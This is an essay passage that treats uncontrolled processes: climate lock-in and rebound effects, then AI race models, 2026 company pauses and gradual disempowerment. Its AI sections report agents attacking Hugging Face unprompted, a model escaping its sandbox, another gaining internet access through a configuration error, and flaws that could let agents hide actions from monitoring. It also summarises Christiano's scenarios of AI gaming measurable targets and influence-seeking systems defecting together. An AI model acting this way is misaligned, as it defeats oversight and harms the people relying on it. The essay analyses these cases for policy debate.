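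The longer trend gives better evidence of structural change. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing demand for energy would otherwise cause. These technologies get cheaper as people buy more of them, so they benefit from the same kind of loop that once favoured the petrol car. The loop behind fossil fuels has weakened, but the change is slow. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) cites United Nations calculations that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5 °C by the end of the century. If countries carry out everything they have planned, emissions will fall by 15 percent at most.

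### Emissions that have not happened yet

People who build a coal plant usually expect to run it for decades. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that all the power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers that existed at the end of 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2 if people used them for as long and as heavily as in the past. Power stations that companies were planning or building would add 188 billion. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C was then between 420 and 580 billion tonnes, so the existing equipment was already enough to exceed it.

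Each tonne of these "committed" emissions still depends on somebody's decision to keep a plant running, so the word is misleading. Tong and colleagues assumed that power stations and industrial boilers last 40 years and run at about half their capacity. When they varied these assumptions, the total ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes. Closing plants five years earlier would avoid 70 to 100 billion tonnes, or roughly two years of the world's current emissions.

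Early closure may also cost less than one would expect. Power stations and industrial plants account for more than three quarters of the committed emissions but were worth only about $5 trillion, less than a quarter of the value of all the equipment. That is about $10 for each tonne of CO2 they would emit. The total cost would include whatever replaces the plants as well as the owners' losses.

Coal capacity can grow while electricity generation from coal falls. *New coal plants hit ‘10-year’ global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) summarises a report by Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power stations. Companies added 97 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2025, the most in ten years, but the world generated 0.6 percent less electricity from coal. In China, capacity grew by 6 percent while output fell by 1.2 percent, because wind and solar power displaced some of the coal. Plants that run less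 also earn less, which makes new ones harder to justify.

Governments sometimes prolong emissions that market competition would otherwise reduce. Owners in the United States planned to close a number of coal plants in 2025, but 59 percent of those closures did not take place. The federal government kept five plants open with "emergency" orders, even though they were losing out to cheaper competitors. A government decided to prolong these plants' emissions in 2025, so they are not an example of a process that nobody controls.

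### Does saving fuel reduce its use?

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that making machines more efficient increases coal consumption instead of reducing it, because cheaper energy leads people to use more of it. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total coal consumption grew tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

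Economists now call this a *rebound effect* and measure it as the share of the expected saving that people lose by using more. Suppose a woman drives 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres, so she uses 800 litres. Switching to a car that uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres should save her 200 litres. But driving is now cheaper, so she drives 11,000 kilometres and uses 660 litres. She saves 140 litres instead of 200, a rebound of 30 percent. Her fuel use would rise only if she drove more than 13,333 kilometres. In general, if people drive η percent more for every 1 percent fall in the cost per kilometre, efficiency raises total fuel use only when η is greater than 1.

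Steve Sorrell reviewed the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre in 2007 and concluded that the direct rebound for home heating and car travel in rich countries is probably below 30 percent. The effect on the whole economy is larger, because people spend what they save on other things that take energy to make. Paul Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues estimated in 2021 that this wider rebound may exceed half of the expected saving, though such estimates are uncertain. Jevons's ironmakers were unusual because railways were spreading and buyers wanted far more iron, so coal use would have grown a lot even without better furnaces. Efficiency therefore usually saves energy, but less than engineers expect, and a tax on carbon can remove the incentive to use more.

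### What happens when emissions stop

Even if people stopped emitting CO2, the oceans, ice and frozen soils would continue to respond to past emissions. This response is independent of people in a different way from carbon lock-in. It doesn't consist of human actions, so it fails the first test. It is more like the fire lit by Hegel's arsonist, which spread by itself through his neighbours' houses. If most of the warming still to come were caused by this response, people would have lost control of it whatever they did about power stations.

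After emissions end, the global temperature would probably not behave like the fire. Scientists call any further warming or cooling after that point the *zero emissions commitment*. *A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Williams, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) explains that it affects how much CO2 people can emit before exceeding a target such as 1.5 °C.

Two opposite effects determine how much the surface temperature changes after emissions stop. The ocean warms slowly, which has held back some of the warming at the surface, and the surface gets warmer as this delayed warming arrives. But the ocean and land also keep absorbing CO2 from the air, which cools the surface. *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026) separates the two effects by fitting a simple model to ten detailed ones. Fifty years after emissions stop, the first effect has added about 0.2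 °C and the second has removed about as much.

If net CO2 emissions fall to zero, the best estimate is that CO2 will cause almost no further warming. The common claim that a lot more warming is already inevitable assumes that the amount of CO2 in the air stays constant, which would require people to go on emitting some. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warm the world by about 0.45 °C, so a year of emissions at the 2026 level adds roughly 0.02 °C. In this respect people have not lost control of the process, because nearly all future warming from CO2 depends on what they do from now on.

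This conclusion has limits. Frontiers in Science's *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* warns that the range of estimates includes significant further warming. The risk also seems to grow with the temperature. In preliminary results from Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, temperatures change little if emissions stop at up to 2 °C of warming, but most of the models continue to warm if emissions stop later. Permafrost, frozen ground that releases CO2 and methane as it thaws, is one possible reason for concern. The IPCC's central estimate was that each degree of warming would release about 66 billion tonnes of CO2 from permafrost by 2100. That is about a year and a half of current human emissions, which is serious but far too little to replace them as the main cause of warming.

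Sea level does behave like the arsonist's fire, because people can no longer prevent it from rising. 21st Century Weather's *Beyond net zero* explains that the oceans will keep warming and rising after emissions reach net zero, and that some of this will continue for centuries. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if people limit warming to 1.5 °C. People can still slow the rise and limit how far it goes.

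The temperature does not fall much once emissions stop. To lower it, people would have to take CO2 out of the air. They already do this by planting forests, but deforestation releases more CO2 than the planted forests remove. According to the Global Carbon Project, newer methods remove less CO2 in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Engels's forest-clearers did not foresee the consequences of their actions, and for most of the nineteenth century neither did people who burned coal. But oil companies in the late twentieth century had some idea of the consequences. For a 2023 article in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every known projection of global warming that scientists at Exxon and ExxonMobil recorded between 1977 and 2003, whether from the company's own models or from outside research. They then compared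 these projections with the temperatures that followed.

Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections by ExxonMobil's scientists proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they projected 0.20 °C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, and their projections were as good as those of independent academics and governments at the time. They also expected that human-caused warming would first be detectable around the year 2000, and they correctly dismissed a coming ice age. In public, the company stressed how little anyone knew, for example in a 2000 newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies misleading the public about what it knew.

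The warming still passes the second test, since Exxon sold oil to make money and had nothing to gain from a hotter planet. But part of the delay in dealing with it was intentional, because Exxon tried to persuade people there was less reason to act. Competition doesn't excuse this. If Exxon had given up oil in 1980, other companies would have sold most of that oil instead, but no competitor forced it to buy advertisements that cast doubt on research its own scientists took seriously.

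### The technosphere

Peter Haff's theory of the technosphere leaves less room for such decisions. The technosphere includes all the world's machines, roads, farms, firms and governments, and the people who work in them. In *Humans and Technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), Haff argues that most people can't control this system, largely because they are so small relative to it. A driver can turn a steering wheel, but she can't steer the world's transport in the same way. She depends on the system for food and shelter, so she has to do work that keeps it going. The system, in turn, has to keep most people well enough to work.

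The technosphere is large. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the concrete, bricks, asphalt, metal and other materials in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes and had just overtaken the dry weight of all living things. At the start of the twentieth century, these materials weighed about 3 percent as much as living things. If the water in plants and animals is included, the materials will not outweigh them until about 2037.

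Weight is a poor measure of control, though, because most of this mass is concrete and gravel, which doesn't do anything unless somebody uses it. Haff's argument also works better for individuals than for organisations. The driver can't redirect world transport, but the European Union can set emission limits for every new car sold in its member states. Governments have also acted globally, for example by agreeing in a treaty to phase out the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Haff could reply that governments are part of the technosphere and depend on it for their taxes. This makes them cautious, but they can still choose between a coal plant and a wind farm.

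### Is "humanity" to blame?

Many scientists speak of the *Anthropocene*, an age in which humans have become a major force in the Earth's history. In 2024, geologists voted against making it an official epoch, but the word remains popular. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg object to the term in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) because it attributes the actions of particular people to the whole species.

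Malm and Hornborg's historical example is steam power. Owners of British cotton mills, not humanity as a whole, decided to introduce it in the early nineteenth century. Malm argues elsewhere that water power was still cheaper at the time, but steam allowed the owners to build in towns, where they could easily find and replace workers. Malm and Hornborg add that in 2008 the rich countries had 18.8 percent of the world's people but had produced 72.7 percent of the CO2 emitted since 1850. An average American emitted as much as several hundred people in Ethiopia or Chad.

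Malm and Hornborg also criticise the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's claim in *The Climate of History* (2009) that the climate crisis, unlike a crisis of capitalism, has no lifeboats for the rich. They point to how differently Hurricane Katrina affected black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans, and how differently the rising sea affects Bangladesh and the Netherlands.

Chakrabarty replied in *Climate and Capital* (2014) by imagining a world with the same number of people and the same cheap fossil energy, but with its wealth shared fairly. This world would be more just, but its climate would be worse, because billions of people who now consume little would use far more energy. He concluded that the history of capitalism alone is not enough to understand the climate crisis.

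Malm and Hornborg better explain who caused climate change. They are also right that the rich will have lifeboats, at least for this century. But Chakrabarty identifies a problem that a fairer distribution would not solve, and it has become more important since they wrote. India's fossil emissions will rise by 4.4 percent in 2026, while those of the United States and the European Union will fall. Much of India's increase comes from people who are getting electricity and transport that richer countries have long had. Meeting these needs without fossil fuels would not harm the climate, so Chakrabarty's thought experiment counts against fossil fuels more than against equality.

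Second nature does not require a single actor called "humanity". A process can escape the control of its participants even if they are a minority and most of its victims never took part. The mill owners who adopted steam probably couldn't have stopped one another, but someone in Chad has suffered from the result without ever having been in their position.

### Who is responsible for what nobody intended?

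In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term *problem of many hands* for a common difficulty in government, which is that when dozens of officials contribute to a harmful policy, it's hard to find anyone responsible for it. Climate change seems to be an extreme case, since billions of people drive cars and heat their homes. Yet Richard Heede calculated in 2014 that coal, oil, gas and cement from only 90 producers accounted for 63 percent of industrial CO2 and methane emissions since 1751. He attributes a car's exhaust to the company that extracted the oil, though one could also attribute it to the driver. Still, his figures suggest that regulating producers might be easiest, since a government can deal with 90 of them more readily than with a billion drivers.

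The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) thought that institutions make the problem worse, which he called *organized irresponsibility*. In one example, a Bavarian glass factory had covered the neighbourhood with dust that contained lead and arsenic, and residents complained of rashes and headaches. Nobody disputed that the dust came from the factory, but three other glass factories nearby emitted the same pollutants. This counted in the defendants' favour, and the judge offered to drop the case for a fine of 10,000 marks. Beck observed that under such rules, the more people pollute, the harder it becomes to hold any of them liable. The same difficulty arises with CO2, because the operator of any power station that emits it can point to thousands of others.

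The American philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) proposed a different idea of responsibility for such cases. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she discusses *structural injustice*, which arises when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules and together leave others exposed to deprivation or domination. She drew on Sartre's account of counter-finality. Looking for a culprit, as courts do, works for theft but not where most people have done nothing unusual. Young argues that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together. This responsibility concerns future action and does not imply guilt.

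For Young, how much each person has to do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. A nurse who drives to work because her village has no bus contributes to climate change, but she can do little beyond voting and campaigning for a bus, while a transport minister can fund one. Young did not want to replace ordinary liability, so an oil company that misleads the public can also be guilty in the usual sense.

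Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, thought Young was too reluctant to blame people. Suppose the minister has the money for the bus and knows she ought to provide it, but does nothing for ten years. Her responsibility was at first only for the future, but once those ten years have passed, Nussbaum sees no reason why the villagers shouldn't blame her for them.

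## Can the companies and states in the AI race slow it down?

Like the minister in Nussbaum's objection to Young, the heads of the leading AI companies know about a danger and have some means to reduce it. But they say competition limits what any of them can do alone. A company that spends three extra months making a model safer may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't.

AI systems that act outside their authorization are a separate problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI could restrict its own agents afterwards, but not its competitors'.

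### What a team gains by cutting precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race can make everyone less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

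A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected result of 0.5. Now one team lowers its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, and its expected result to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut its precautions, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. Each then has an expected result of only 0.25, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. But a team that went back to full precautions alone would win one race in eight. Like the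 hotel owners on the lake, both teams end up worse off, and neither can improve its position by itself.

In general, when *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they settle on a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or on full safety if this exceeds 1. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*.

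More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. Teams also take fewer precautions when μ is small, because they can then make up for a lack of skill by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Their more surprising result is about information. The table gives the percentage chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas for capabilities between 0 and 1.

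| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |

If a team knows only its own capability, it takes more risks when it is weak. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can keep. Suppose it is 0.1 ahead of its one rival, with an enmity of 1, and sets its safety at 0.3. The rival can then win with a safety of 0.19. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.1, and the rival could then draw level only by dropping all its precautions, which would make a disaster certain. Close races are the most dangerous, and teams can't react to a close race if they don't know it is close.

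Knowing rivals' capabilities can also make a race safer. With an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own, because a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still win.

### Races that last longer than one round

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. For instance, all teams feel the same enmity towards one another, and the model goes straight to the final result, so teams can't react to each other over time. The model has only one race with one winner, and no customers or governments. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, although in practice a company that sells AI to banks may win business by being secure. The model also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the race.

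Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams compete over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety may be caught, in which case it earns nothing. If ignoring precautions doubles a team's speed, that team gets two thirds of the market against a careful rival, instead of half. But if the chance of being caught is above one in four, its expected share falls below half and it would do better to be careful, leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first. Outside inspectors could therefore change the outcome even if the teams disliked each other as much as before.

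Information can also have the opposite effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The likely reason is that such an agreement, like the hotel owners', depends on noticing when somebody breaks it. In a single race, a team that knows its rival's strength can judge how much risk it needs to take, but in a continuing race it can use the same knowledge to check whether the rival is keeping its word.

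People don't always behave as such models predict, so researchers have also run an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices depended on how the opponent played, how the game had begun and the fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. Executives have far more at stake than the participants did, and they answer to lawyers and boards. But the result suggests that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones would not be enough if the cautious ones still feared losing.

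### What companies have done alone

According to these models, a company that slows down alone would end up worse off. In 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes Claude, each slowed down alone for short periods.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two signs of growing risk: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking capability. The pause was unilateral and did not delay Astra for long. The model was already on the market on 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) wrote *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises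 it's being responsible*.

Later that month, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models. It used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

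OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than this suggests, because a company short of computing power can use some of the computers freed by pausing training to serve paying customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

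Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own security, so it would have had reason to stop even without concern about the industry's pace. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that a company can choose to slow down. Anthropic postponed *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted this. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. Pre-training was due to start in January unless the company was still dissatisfied with its progress.

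Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The article, which is unsympathetic to him, also reports four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that count is right, Google did not use the autumn to slow down. Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much at first. It had just gone public, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and six weeks is too short to show how much a year's delay would hurt the company.

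### Why companies want rules for everyone

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, in an essay whose title echoed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce those risks.

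His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and six METR researchers have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

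A company can take only the first step alone. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, because the rules that stop petrol stations from forming a cartel can also make it harder for AI companies to agree on a safer pace.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, also endorsed it, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse but would not necessarily slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

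That possibility is one reason the race could sustain itself. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company with a better model can therefore build the next one sooner, which gives its competitors a stronger reason to catch up before the gap grows. This loop meets the third test for second nature more clearly than competition for customers alone would.

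Anthropic has tried to weaken the loop with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model to develop more capable ones, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own. If building a successor took no time at all, a 14-day wait would still limit a company to 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. At the pace of one new model every four months, a 14-day wait makes much less difference, especially since older models can keep helping in the meantime. The Straits Times sees the gap between Amodei's recommendation and Anthropic's policy as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

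His position is consistent, because a company can want a 90-day rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone, just as a shop owner can open on Sundays and still support a law against it. OpenAI makes a similar argument. It complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards, and it wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before they go beyond agreed levels of capability. It has also started to publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing such information could make a close race more dangerous. Publishing it makes more sense if companies are going to agree on limits and need to know whether the others respect them.

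So far, the companies and states in the race have mainly made voluntary commitments. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Unlike the pauses, it is a joint commitment, but the companies that signed face no legal penalty for leaving, and it does not bind companies that never signed.

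A law would be stronger. Amodei's proposal includes independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and thresholds companies must meet before going further. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of a law, though Trump could veto it. Some safety experts think Amodei's proposal is too weak to prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

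### Washington and Beijing

Even a strict American law would not cover Chinese companies. Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and ensure that no slowdown lets China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

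In the race model's terms, both reactions show high enmity. Enmity is partly a judgement about how bad a rival's victory would be, which people can exaggerate. A president who believes the winner gets everything will accept more risk than one who expects both countries to keep trading and competing afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

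The two governments have made a small start. In September, during a state visit, they took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House encouraged further cooperation. A hotline is a small commitment, because neither side has to train fewer models, but it could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It may also give officials practice in sharing information, which any agreement on pace would require. Verifying compliance with such an agreement would be much harder than running a hotline, and Amodei himself expects it to be difficult.

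Either government could do a good deal without the other. Amodei argues that chip controls and the American lead leave room for reasonable precautions at home. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". If they are right about the lead, the United States can slow down somewhat despite competition with China, though that competition is a reason to limit how far.

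### Does talk of a race serve those who run it?

A company that says it can't slow down alone has a convenient excuse for carrying on. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. He points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent (*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026) writes that the word "frontier" in such proposals "functions like a moat". Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a leader has more to gain from a slower race than a company trying to catch up.

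These critics identify a real conflict of interest, but a company can benefit from describing a race and still be unable to end it. The employers in Elster's example of English and Irish workers could likewise profit from a quarrel they hadn't started. Karpf himself accepts that commercial competition leads to bad outcomes. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about who should set the rules, and the conflict of interest is a good reason to leave that to legislators rather than companies.

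Mowshowitz's more awkward objection is that Anthropic helps create the race it complains about. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example of safety that others have to follow. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He believes the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place.

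Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a stop or pause is feasible depends on what competitors and other countries would do, and the brief pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about that. He considers stopping undesirable because he judges that the benefits of AI are worth pursuing, that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can make it safe. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies can make AI safe. As long as he thinks stopping is undesirable, competition can't be the only reason his company continues.

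## Could AI make institutions independent of people?

Anthropic can decide to slow down because people run it and other people pay it. If its engineers refused to start a training run or its customers left, its chief executive would have to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence keeps economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could end it by replacing human labour and participation, even if no AI system tried to seize power. The paper calls the resulting loss of human influence over institutions *gradual disempowerment*.

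### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a greater but less visible influence because institutions need their work and spending. A café needs staff and customers, and its customers can pay for coffee because somebody else needs their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. An economy that runs on people's work and purchases will mostly produce things that people want, even if nobody intends this.

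States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. Cultures need people to pass them on, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

People who are needed are not always treated well. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them terribly. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need, which enslaved workers could do only at great risk. The premise is therefore most plausible for societies in which people are free to quit, strike and vote.

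### What replacement would change

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Companies would adopt it under the same pressure as Marx's manufacturer, who had to match his rival's costs.

Suppose a government cares only about its revenue and taxes wages at 30 percent. A training programme that costs 10 million and raises wages by 50 million brings in 15 million in tax, so even this government would pay for it. If AI later does much of the trainees' work and the programme raises wages by only 20 million, it brings in 6 million and the government loses 4 million. The government would then cancel the programme unless it had another reason to help people, such as an election or a fear of unrest. Kulveit and colleagues worry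 that these reasons could weaken too, because AI could help a government predict and suppress protests, and automated police would not question their orders.

One example from culture began in 2023, when users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot came across a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. They posted their conversations online, and the posts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

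Keeping a person involved may not prevent such changes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work no longer reflects what people working without AI would value. If these teams are more efficient, they could still displace people who work without AI.

The process could also sustain itself through what Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A law firm that expects AI to do the work of junior lawyers hires fewer of them. Ten years later it has fewer experienced lawyers, so it needs AI more. Students who see this coming may choose not to study law. This loop would meet the third test for second nature.

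Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not keep one another in check. If companies stopped needing workers, voters could make the state tax the companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue. The companies could also use their profits to lobby for rules that increase those profits.

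These connections can limit decline as well as spread it, since a strong democracy can restrain companies. All three systems will get worse together only if the incentives to replace people outweigh whatever resists them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to strengthen those incentives over time, but don't estimate how strong they will become.

### States that live on oil

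Some states already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, because their revenue comes from rents, mainly from oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how governments can become less responsive when they don't need to tax people.

Kuwait fits the comparison fairly well. Its citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. The emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. But the state also provides generously for its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for a tax on AI, but overlooks such provision when it claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies suggest that people can have little say in government and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish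 such *relative* disempowerment from the *absolute* kind, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive easy money if people built them first. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

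The comparison may also understate the danger, because oil states still need people to pump the oil and staff the army. In Iran, striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah in 1979. A state that had automated its main industries and security forces would not have this weakness.

### Two earlier versions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is better at achieving goals that people can easily measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented. An AI system used to lower the number of reports might do so more effectively by discouraging complaints than by catching burglars. People would notice and correct such problems at first. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also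 pursue something measurable. Christiano expected people to grow richer for a while, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

He also described a more sudden failure. Training might happen to produce AI systems that seek influence, since behaving well is a good way to gain it. Many of them could then stop cooperating at the same time, during a war or another crisis. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require such systems.

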